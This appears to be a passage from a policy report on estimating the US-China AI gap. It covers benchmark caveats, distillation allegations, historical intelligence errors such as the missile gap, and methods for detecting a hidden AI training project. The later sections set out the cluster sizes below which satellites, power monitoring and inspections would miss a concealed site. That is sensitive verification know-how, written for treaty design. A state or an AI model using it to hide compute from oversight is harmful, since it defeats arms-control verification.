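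The change lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score by nine points. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives its score on the old index as 55, fourth in the world and three points behind the leader. On the new index it scored 46, while the leading score was again 58. Some of the drop may come from test questions Kimi had seen in training. But the new index also gives more weight to scientific research tasks, where Kimi is weak, so the drop doesn't measure how much it had memorised.

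Benchmark scores depend just as much on computing budgets. Most leading models can do better by working longer on a problem, which costs more. On the new index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which cost ten times as much per task. That 23-point difference is almost twice the gap between Opus and Kimi. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 11 points higher than its predecessor of the same size, but it wrote about 43,000 tokens per task instead of 26,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). Part of the improvement may come from using more computing power on each answer.

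An early claim by the United Arab Emirates about its AI depended on the testing method. In May 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre, advertised its Falcon 40B as the world's top-ranked open model, citing a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. The following month Hugging Face looked into why Meta's LLaMA model scored so much lower on the leaderboard than in Meta's own paper. On one widely used set of exam questions, Falcon scored about 53% and LLaMA's largest version about 49% with the leaderboard's software, but LLaMA led by about 64% to 56% with the test's original method.

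### Developers' scores and outside tests

CAISI's study of DeepSeek V4 shows how far a developer's comparison can differ from an outsider's. DeepSeek's own results put V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) found V4 closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The table gives CAISI's scores on six of its nine tests.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
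|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 91% | 90% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 94% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Software | Private | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Mostly private | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | Public | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek doesn't seem to have invented its scores, since CAISI got the same result when it ran GPQA-Diamond to check its own set-up. DeepSeek and CAISI mainly chose different tests. V4 did much worse on the private tests, as one would expect if it had seen public questions in training. But it also did badly on the public cybersecurity test, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation, and V4 may simply be weaker at some kinds of work.

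CAISI uses a statistical model to combine the test results into a single score, with the chance of success depending on the difference between an AI's ability and a task's difficulty. Opus 4.6 scored 999, 199 points more than V4, so its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high. If V4 had a 50% chance, Opus would have about a 75% chance.

This overall score also depends on how CAISI weights its tests. It gives five subjects equal weight, though cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one test each. If only the nine tests counted, the three on which V4 fell furthest behind Opus would make up half of its score under this weighting. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked them to make V4 look bad, but other reasonable weights would have given a different lag. The day before CAISI published its study, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open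 weights model launches* (2026) put V4 at 52 and GPT-5.5 at 60.

CAISI (2025) found a similar pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it judged the best Chinese model at its release. The model scored 93% on a mathematics test, against GPT-5's 92%, but solved only 40% of the tasks on a cybersecurity test, against GPT-5's 74%.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI, reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but the public can't use the American models in that form, so the gap may be smaller for an ordinary attacker.

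### A referee with a side

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs American export controls. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. When CAISI published its first study of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He had picked the comparison that suited him, much as a state newspaper might. His claim was fair for cybersecurity, where DeepSeek's V3.1 solved 37% of one set of tasks and GPT-5 solved 66%, but wrong for general knowledge, where the models scored 89% and 90% respectively on a standard test.

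CAISI's later findings are more credible because some of them were unwelcome in Washington. In 2025 CAISI said that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. But in 2026 it found that V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, and that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in the world when it came out. Independent researchers have reached broadly similar conclusions. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, found a lag of that size for GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model. However, outsiders can't check PortBench, because CAISI has to keep the questions secret to stop developers from training on them.

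American officials don't always play down Chinese AI. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China wrote that Chinese models offered "near-frontier performance" and were no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Chinese models had improved in the 14 months since Lutnick's statement, but the two messages also had different purposes. Lutnick was warning people off foreign AI, while the committees wanted Washington to support an American alternative.

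### Chinese developers who say they are behind

Some Chinese developers publish unflattering results. Moonshot's table for Kimi K3.1 Pro shows it 30 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of scientific research tasks. Artificial Analysis later measured a 29-point gap on a similar test. On a general test of computer work, Moonshot reported a score of 65.7% for its model, and Artificial Analysis measured 67%. Zhipu also claimed only that its model was close to Anthropic's best public coding model at the time, although CAISI thought even this was too generous.

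Chinese coverage can be equally frank. In *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, published on the Chinese technology site DoNews, 杨 (2026) reported that the gap between the best open and closed models had grown from 3 points to 12.

Developers could have strategic reasons to admit weakness. A company that looks less threatening may attract fewer American restrictions, and one short of chips may want to persuade Beijing to help. But companies also have a commercial reason to be honest when customers can run the same tests, and there is no public evidence that officials asked developers to be modest. Moonshot's figures are too close to the independent ones to count as understatement.

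### Did China copy its progress from American models?

American officials increasingly attribute China's AI results to distillation, a common technique in which developers train one model on the outputs of another to copy some of its abilities. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 and that developers now often use it to create training data. Most people in the field accept distillation research as long as the researchers aren't building a commercial rival to the model they are learning from.

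On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a joint warning about "industrial-scale" distillation. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said these companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes systems that spread the requests across many accounts and platforms, which suggests the companies knew the American providers would object.

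The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), but awareness doesn't mean that the government approved or ordered it.

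The volume alone can't show how much the Chinese models gained. Even ten billion tokens from American models would be less than 0.1% of the tokens DeepSeek used to train V3. But a model can learn more from a small number of well-worked solutions than from a great deal of ordinary text.

SCSP gives the most detailed figures, which come from Anthropic:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
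|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

SCSP warns that these figures are a provider's allegations, that nobody has independently verified them, and that they cover different periods. The figures also don't match the companies' success very well. Anthropic attributes almost 200 times as many exchanges with Claude to Alibaba as to DeepSeek, and far fewer to Moonshot, which built K3, than to Alibaba. However, the companies may have taken more from other American models.

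The timing also counts against the claim that distillation closed the gap. The American lead shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to about three in January 2025, then grew to about nine by November 2025, according to SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's scores. Most of the narrowing came before the campaigns described in the agencies' warning, or just as they began. Some copying may have started earlier, since Microsoft's researchers reportedly saw people linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI in 2024, according to Just Security. SCSP says benchmark scores can't separate China's own engineering progress from gains due to distillation.

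The House committees went further in their November report, finding that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". The chairmen cite federal investigations into fake accounts and proxy networks. These investigations support the claim that Chinese companies harvested outputs from American models, but showing that "much" of the progress rests on them would require an estimate of how good the Chinese models would have been otherwise. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been more cautious in his April memo, writing that distillation produced cheaper models without the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. If so, copying alone would be unlikely to explain why Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model that Artificial Analysis tested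 on computer work.

DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation. During the review of its R1 paper for the journal Nature in 2025, it said that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web data that included AI-written text. The denial covers only R1 and came a year before the agencies' warning. SCSP reports that Alibaba also denied an allegation, but a separate one about the supply of chips.

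An outside auditor could use the American companies' logs to see which accounts asked for what and to check whether Anthropic had attributed those accounts correctly. To find out how much the answers helped, researchers would also need to examine the Chinese companies' training data or compare similar models trained with and without such answers.

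## How do hiding and boasting distort a rival's estimate?

Governments estimate a rival's strength from what their searches find and from what the rival says. Hiding makes an unsuccessful search less informative, and boasting adds a claim that is hard to check. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large these effects are.

### The arithmetic of an empty search

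Suppose an analyst sees a 10% chance that a rival has a large undisclosed project, and a search would find such a project 60% of the time if the rival did nothing to hide it. Of 1,000 rivals like this one, 100 would have a project, and the search would miss 40 of them. It would also find nothing at the 900 rivals without one. Only 40 of the 940 empty searches would have missed a project, so after an empty search the analyst should lower the estimate from 10% to about 4%. If hiding cuts the detection rate to 20%, the search would miss 80 of the 100 projects, and the estimate should fall only to about 8%.

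In practice the analyst doesn't know how well the rival hides. If a search finds nothing and she assumes a 60% detection rate when the real one is 20%, she will put the chance of a hidden capability at 4% when it should be 8%. Repeating the search helps if the attempts are independent. Five such searches that find nothing, each with a 20% detection rate, would lower the chance to about 3.5%. But five satellite passes over an underground site will probably all fail for the same reason, so they provide little more evidence than one.

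An analyst can also overestimate the rival's ability to hide its capabilities. If she thinks the rival can hide anything, her estimate will stay at 10% no matter how many searches fail.

Now suppose the rival announces that it has the project. If 90% of strong states and 80% of weak ones would make this boast, then out of 1,000 states, 90 strong and 720 weak ones boast, and the chance that this one is strong rises from 10% to only 11%. The boast carries almost no information because weak states make it nearly as often as strong ones, which is Fearon's point about cheap talk. If the analyst wrongly thinks that only 10% of weak states would bluff, she will raise her estimate to 50% because she underestimates how often weak states boast.

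### The bomber gap

In 1955 the Soviet Union flew its new long-range bomber, the Bison, at an air display. It probably had only ten Bisons at the time. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of American estimates in this period, the same ten aircraft seem to have flown past in different formations, so observers thought they saw at least 20. Air forces never have all their aircraft ready to fly at once, so analysts inferred that the Soviets might have 40.

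In March 1956, a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 400 Bison and 300 Bear heavy bombers in service by mid-1959. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in total and kept about 100 Bears in service, so the forecast was too high by at least 500 aircraft.

The trick at the air display accounts directly for about 30 of these, or 6% at most. It also contributed indirectly by helping to persuade analysts that a crash programme had begun, but they supplied the rest of the reasoning themselves. The 1956 estimate admitted that the evidence was incomplete and that the forecast rested partly on judgments about what Soviet leaders would think they needed. One of these judgments was that Moscow would put substantial effort into long-range bombers, but it preferred missiles.

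Better evidence took time to have its full effect on American estimates. In July 1956 American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet long-range bomber bases and found no Bison bombers, and the White House used the pictures to refuse Air Force requests for more bombers. The 1957 estimate still expected 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers by 1960. The 1958 estimate cut this to between 100 and 200, as John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, noted in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

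### The missile gap

The fear of Soviet missiles began with real achievements. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. These events proved that the Soviet Union could build a very large rocket, but not that it was making many of them.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted in February 1959 that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". According to an internal history in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, two of the agency's papers that year accepted mass production as a fact.

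The table compares the forecasts that American agencies approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Majority forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The forecasts came largely from reasoning about Soviet goals. In the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, the agencies explained that they had calculated how many missiles Moscow would need for purposes such as destroying American bomber bases. Most agencies thought Moscow wanted enough to deter an attack and to strike first if necessary. The Air Force thought Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority" and would therefore have 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964.

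Neither view accounted for a Soviet decision to deploy very few of the first ICBMs, the SS-6. The missile was hard to handle and needed huge support facilities, and its fuel could not be stored in it for long. Analysts saw the Soviets keep testing it and reasonably, but wrongly, concluded that they would deploy it widely.

A later estimate, from August 1960, lets us separate the effect of Soviet deception from that of American assumptions. All the agencies had heard the same boasts, and they had much the same evidence because the Air Force had by then shared its private list of suspected launch sites. The Army and Navy forecast that the Soviet Union would have 200 ICBMs in mid-1963, the CIA forecast 400 and the Air Force 700, but it actually had 91.

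The CIA's forecast was too high by 309 ICBMs, and about two-thirds of that error (200) was its difference from the Army and Navy's forecast. For the Air Force, the difference was 500 out of 609, or about four-fifths. Soviet deception can't easily explain these differences, because it was aimed at everyone. That leaves at most about a third of the CIA's error and a fifth of the Air Force's for deception to explain, and the Army and Navy's own assumptions may account for some of that. British analysts had very similar raw intelligence and made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs.

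This division is rough. The same boast may have affected the Air Force more because it already expected a large Soviet force. The percentages also don't capture how much Soviet secrecy mattered, since none of these forecasts would still have been believed if foreigners had been free to travel around the Soviet Union and look.

The pattern of disagreement suggests self-interest. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and long-range missiles, could expect more money if the Soviet force was large. The Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget and produced the lowest figures. According to the internal CIA history, the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

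### How analysts proved that the missiles weren't there

To disprove the missile gap, analysts had to show that the suspected Soviet missiles did not exist, in a country covering a sixth of the world's land. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 possible launch sites. It confirmed only the known test range and rated four other sites as possible and most of the rest as doubtful or negative. The Air Force replied that the searches were missing critical evidence, which was hard to refute because spy planes had photographed only part of the country.

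Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, used what American contractors told him about deploying missiles to work out that a Soviet force of about 500 would involve up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. A project of that size should have left signs even if nobody had photographed the launchers. In the terms of the earlier example, he was arguing that a large programme had a high detection rate, so finding nothing should have lowered the estimate a good deal.

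Better intelligence corrected the American overestimate of Soviet missiles. In August 1960, the first successful American spy satellite brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. In spring 1961, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September, an expert panel put the number of working Soviet missile launchers at no more than 25, and the agencies sharply cut their estimate.

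By then the United States was ahead, and probably had been since 1959. The alarm after the 1957 launches had led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Khrushchev's boasts helped keep that alarm alive, so he may have strengthened the rival he was trying to intimidate. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argued that the agencies' estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and put more weight on the Soviet launches. The CIA was defending its own record, but the launches would certainly have alarmed Americans regardless of the estimates.

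### Iraq's true denial

Before the American invasion of 2003, Iraq's government truthfully denied having chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, but few foreign governments believed it. In October 2002, an American National Intelligence Estimate concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme.

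Iraq would have denied having weapons even if it had them, so the denial alone gave no reason to lower the estimate. There was also reason to raise it, because Iraqi officials had lied to United Nations inspectors in the early 1990s, destroyed weapons in secret without keeping proper records, and then could not prove that the weapons were gone. The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, wanted Iran to fear that he might still have them. He was trying to satisfy the inspectors at the same time, but reassuring them would have weakened his position with Iran.

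Unlike with the missile forecasts, nobody can put percentages on Iraq's part in the mistake, but several of the errors that a presidential commission identified in 2005 were American. Analysts mistook aluminium tubes for parts for uranium enrichment machines, although specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought they were for rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons came mainly from a defector, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up, and Iraq's government had planted neither this claim nor the one about the tubes.

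The commission called the agencies "dead wrong" on almost all their main judgments. It found that analysts had started by assuming Iraq still had weapons and had in effect demanded proof that it didn't. They often took missing evidence to mean that Iraq was hiding its weapons well, much as the Air Force had reasoned in 1960. The commission found no sign that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, but it had no mandate to examine how politicians used those conclusions.

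This attitude came partly from an earlier surprise. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much further along than American agencies had thought, and analysts were determined not to miss such a programme again.

### The DeepSeek surprise

Observers made the opposite mistake with DeepSeek. According to Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026), hardly anyone had heard of the company before investors wiped about $1 trillion off American technology shares in early 2025. There is little public evidence on whether American intelligence agencies had given any warning. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) quotes an article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, which reported that senior policymakers from the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.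 The article took this to suggest that the agencies had not gone beyond initial research.

Officials' surprise makes it plausible that nobody warned them, but doesn't prove it. An agency could have written a classified warning that they didn't read or take seriously. Officials also have an interest in saying that nobody could have warned them.

DeepSeek had hidden very little of what mattered. It had published its V3 model, with a technical report, a month before the markets fell, and R1 had been available for a week. Analysts could have seen what the models could do without secret intelligence, by looking at a small company and taking its results seriously.

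AI Frontiers argues that watching chips, computing power and data centres is not enough, because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can also produce rapid progress. In the arithmetic above, a search for large data centres has a low detection rate for a clever training method, even if nobody is hiding it. Many observers had assumed that the country with the most chips would keep a long lead. Some people then overcorrected, treating the 2,048 chips in V3's training run as all that catching up required.

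New models from Moonshot and Alibaba surprised Washington again in July 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow (2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*), "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." A month earlier, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) had called China's progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. After being surprised twice, analysts may now be tempted to assume the worst, as their predecessors did over Iraq.

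### How far behind is China?

Estimates of the American lead range from a few weeks to a year or more. Some experts put it at three years or more in late 2022. In July 2026 Chow wrote that it had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Four months later Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might drop up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

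Part of this swing comes from timing. Chow wrote within days of the Moonshot and Alibaba releases, and the measured lag drops with each Chinese release, then grows again when an American company responds. Ahmed's figure was also a warning about how far Chinese models could fall behind, so it doesn't contradict a smaller lag in July.

**The choice of tests** explains another part of the disagreement between estimates. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, put the lag at three to six months in May 2025 using public Elo rankings, which rate models by how they do against each other. According to The Cipher Brief, DeepSeek acknowledged the same gap when it released V4 in April 2026, while Epoch AI's broader estimate was closer to seven months. CAISI, which included tests with private questions, found V4 about eight months behind. These figures could all be right, because a model can be close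 to the frontier in mathematics and far from it in hacking.

The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) gave a range of three to 12 months in its summary of a June 2026 report from the think tank CNAS, which it published with a partial translation. The wide range is unsurprising because the report covers seven Chinese developers and many kinds of work. The leading Chinese models scored about 50% on a difficult software test, while two American models scored more than 55%. In a cybersecurity test, several Chinese models still needed human guidance for complex attacks, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5 could carry out some of them alone.

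CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that Washington should worry less about how far China lags and more about what Chinese models can do. A model that can attack a power grid is dangerous even if a better American one exists. This argument is useful for planning defences, but less useful to a government deciding whether to race, since that decision depends on who is ahead.

**Percentages and months** measure different things. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, found that the gap in performance fell from 9% in May 2026 to a record low of 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). This sounds as if China was catching up, but a score gap can shrink while the lag in time stays the same. In this invented example, Chinese models always match the American score of six months earlier:

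| | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best American score | 60 | 75 | 85 | 90 |
| Best Chinese score | 40 | 60 | 75 | 85 |
| Gap in points | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Lag in months | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The gap in points falls by three-quarters because American scores rise more slowly as they approach 100. Tests that models have nearly mastered therefore make a follower look closer to the leader than it is.

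Release dates can mislead as well, because developers finish models before they release them. A Chinese model that matched the general ability of Mythos Preview in October 2026 would be four months behind Anthropic's comparable public model, six months behind the announcement of Mythos and further behind the date Anthropic first had Mythos working. If Chinese developers held back their models for as long, the delays would cancel out and release dates would give about the right lag.

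Outsiders don't know how long Chinese companies wait before releasing their models. Carlos Perez, a security specialist quoted by The Cipher Brief, notes that China has models it hasn't released, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than the public one. An analyst who finds no better Chinese model among the published ones should barely change their estimate of what Chinese companies have in-house, because a withheld model wouldn't be there.

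Interests affect these figures, as they did in 1960. At an event described in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a speaker from an American AI company put the American lead at six to nine months and said it would probably be about 18 months without distillation. The first figure is in line with independent estimates. The second depends on how much Chinese developers gained from American outputs, which nobody has measured, and it supports the crackdown that the speaker's company wanted. A comfortable lead is useful to American officials too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that China was willing to hold useful talks on AI because the United States was ahead.

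### What Chinese analysts can see

Chinese estimates of American AI are harder to find. American intelligence agencies publish an annual threat assessment, which in March 2026 called China the "most capable competitor" in AI, but there is no known public Chinese estimate of America's unreleased models. DeepSeek's admission that it was three to six months behind is one of the clearest Chinese judgments, and it concerns models that anyone could use. The 3% gap reported in China Daily measures performance rather than months of lag.

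Chinese publications also reuse American estimates. Huxiu presented the CNAS report, which was meant to warn Washington, as a rare admission by American hawks that they were losing ground. If an American threat assessment exaggerates Chinese strength, Chinese coverage of it can therefore seem to confirm the exaggeration, even though both rest on the same evidence.

American companies often announce the models they withhold, which helps Beijing's analysts, but the analysts still have to decide how much of each announcement to believe. In April 2026 a sceptic in Beijing could have dismissed Anthropic's claims about Mythos as advertising. By July Anthropic had published an attack on the HAWK signature scheme that Mythos had helped to find. This was better evidence because cryptographers in China could check the mathematics themselves.

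## Could a state keep a large AI project secret?

A state could probably hide a large AI project's purpose for longer than its existence. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, enough electricity to run them and hundreds of people, and a rival can look for all of these. Most research on how to find them comes from people designing treaties to limit AI, because governments are unlikely to accept limits they can't check. Four of the papers discussed here come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation whose researchers propose an international halt to developing superintelligence. None of the papers tests a method on a real hidden AI project, so their ratings are informed guesses.

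### What shows and what doesn't

Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW), as much as roughly 120,000 American homes use. Some new data centres are far larger. In 2025 Meta announced plans for a 1,000 MW data centre, which could power about 770,000 H100s.

Nearly all of that power turns into heat, so a large site needs heavy cooling equipment as well as a substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists other features that analysts can pick out in commercial images, such as big halls with pale, flat roofs and rows of backup generators. Repeated images also show construction progress. In the study, images of two sites, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, didn't always match what their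 owners had announced.

Large projects also need a lot of people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at RAND, gives counts of the contributors named in developers' own papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. The developers' lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres.

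Research on better algorithms is much less visible. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than a single server of eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a laboratory eventually needs more chips to learn which ones to trust.

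A secret project can also use a publicly known data centre. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from Epoch AI that even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who uses it, or how much. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably did their cryptography research in known data centres, and a satellite photograph would not have revealed the work.

A state could also spread a project over many small clusters. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) judges that nobody could hide a frontier-scale data centre, but that a distributed project would be much harder to see, though it would cost its owner more. Rahman recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and examining financial records.

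### How small a site can each method find?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty and rates how useful each detection method would be to one country checking another. The table combines these ratings with Scher and Thiergart's estimates of how soon the methods could be ready. The estimates assume as much political will as the United States had after the September 11 attacks, and Scher and Thiergart have little confidence in most of them.

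| Method | What it can find | Smallest cluster for which it is very useful (H100-equivalents) | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, visible and infrared | Large buildings, cooling equipment, construction, steady heat | 10,000 | Under a year |
| Power monitoring | Big loads that run day and night | 10,000 | Power lines are visible now, but utility records need the host's help |
| Supply-chain records | Who bought the chips | 16 | Under a year for a register of owners |
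| Whistleblowers | Any kind of hidden work | 16 | Under a year |
| Inspections | Whether a suspected site holds AI chips | 100 | As soon as the host lets inspectors in |

The 10,000-chip limit for satellite detection comes mainly from cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten explain in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that a site of this size draws about 10 MW and usually has cooling towers, though the building can be quite small. This combination is unusual, since only 3% of small and medium-sized American commercial buildings have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same type of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 has no distinctive features on the outside.

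The evidence for the limit is thin. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a small sample, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

Even so, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese models that surprised Washington, could each have been trained at a site too small for satellites to pick out reliably. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 chips for V3, which would draw about 3 MW. Will DePue's best estimate, based on traces in Kimi K3's weights, is that it was trained on the equivalent of 5,000 to 7,500 H100s. The companies may well have used part of a larger data centre, but satellite images would not have shown what that part was doing.

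These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten consider a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents difficult to conceal, but they think that analysts can't rule out a hidden one of 10,000 to 100,000. Rahman thinks that frontier-scale data centres can't be hidden. The two views are compatible if "frontier-scale" means the sites of several hundred megawatts or more that leading American companies now build.

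### Electricity and purchases

A rival can see large power lines from space, but it needs records from the utility to know how much electricity a building uses. A high figure also doesn't prove that the building holds AI chips, because it could be a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 of these mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of about 75 MW each, which is enough for almost 58,000 H100s. Smaller loads are even harder to interpret, because a cluster of 100 chips uses no more power than many ordinary businesses.

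Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make the world's AI chips, so there are few places to watch. AI accounted for less than a fifth of the electricity data centres used in 2024, so inspectors who visited every large data centre would mostly find work unrelated to AI, some of it secret for other reasons.

Sales records already account for most chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located the buildings that house only 15% of them. They think further work could reduce the number of untraced chips from 4.5 million to about a million. That would be a very loose upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, since reaching it would require a single owner to gather all the missing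 chips in one place.

Tracking works best for chips that haven't been made yet. An unknown number of smuggled chips are already in China, and even Nvidia's own audit at first failed to find 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips. Tracking also requires each side to open its chip industry to the other. American officials can't follow Huawei's chips from the factory without Chinese help, and Chinese officials would need confidential sales records from Nvidia.

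### People who might talk

A project with more staff is more likely to leak. Suppose that each person who knows the secret has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. With 287 people, the number credited with work on GPT-4, the chance of at least one leak within a year is about 76%. With 30 people, it is 14% within one year and 53% within five. The real chances could be much lower, because a state would choose people it trusted and watch them closely.

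This arithmetic also casts doubt on one of the table's ratings. Scher and colleagues consider whistleblowers very useful even for a cluster of 16 H100s, but a couple of people could run the two servers that make up such a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten argue more convincingly that smaller sites leave less information behind because fewer people work there. AI may further reduce the number of workers by taking over engineering work, though Baker and colleagues expect projects to keep some human managers, builders and maintenance staff.

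Whistleblower programmes are cheap, and existing ones can be copied. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial wrongdoing 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposes a state's secret project would need protection more than money, so the draft treaty offers asylum. Reports would also need checking, because human sources can lie, as the Iraqi defector known as Curveball did about Iraq's biological weapons.

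A state can use spies to look for a secret AI project without the other state's cooperation. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make human sources more important, because it will flood other channels with noise and disinformation and may make electronic communications less secure. But the article also suggests that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where an intelligence officer will operate, which may make spies easier to catch.

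### Inspections

Inspectors will recognise a large data centre as soon as they enter it, but they first need to know where it is. The draft treaty would allow at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in any country, and a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325. Inspections could therefore confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but finding the site would require other methods.

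The host would have to open a site within 24 hours, and inspectors could watch the exits and check vehicles in the meantime. But the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China. As drafted, either government could apparently block an inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right to inspect any facility, which the host cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this right.

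### Would the seabed be a good hiding place?

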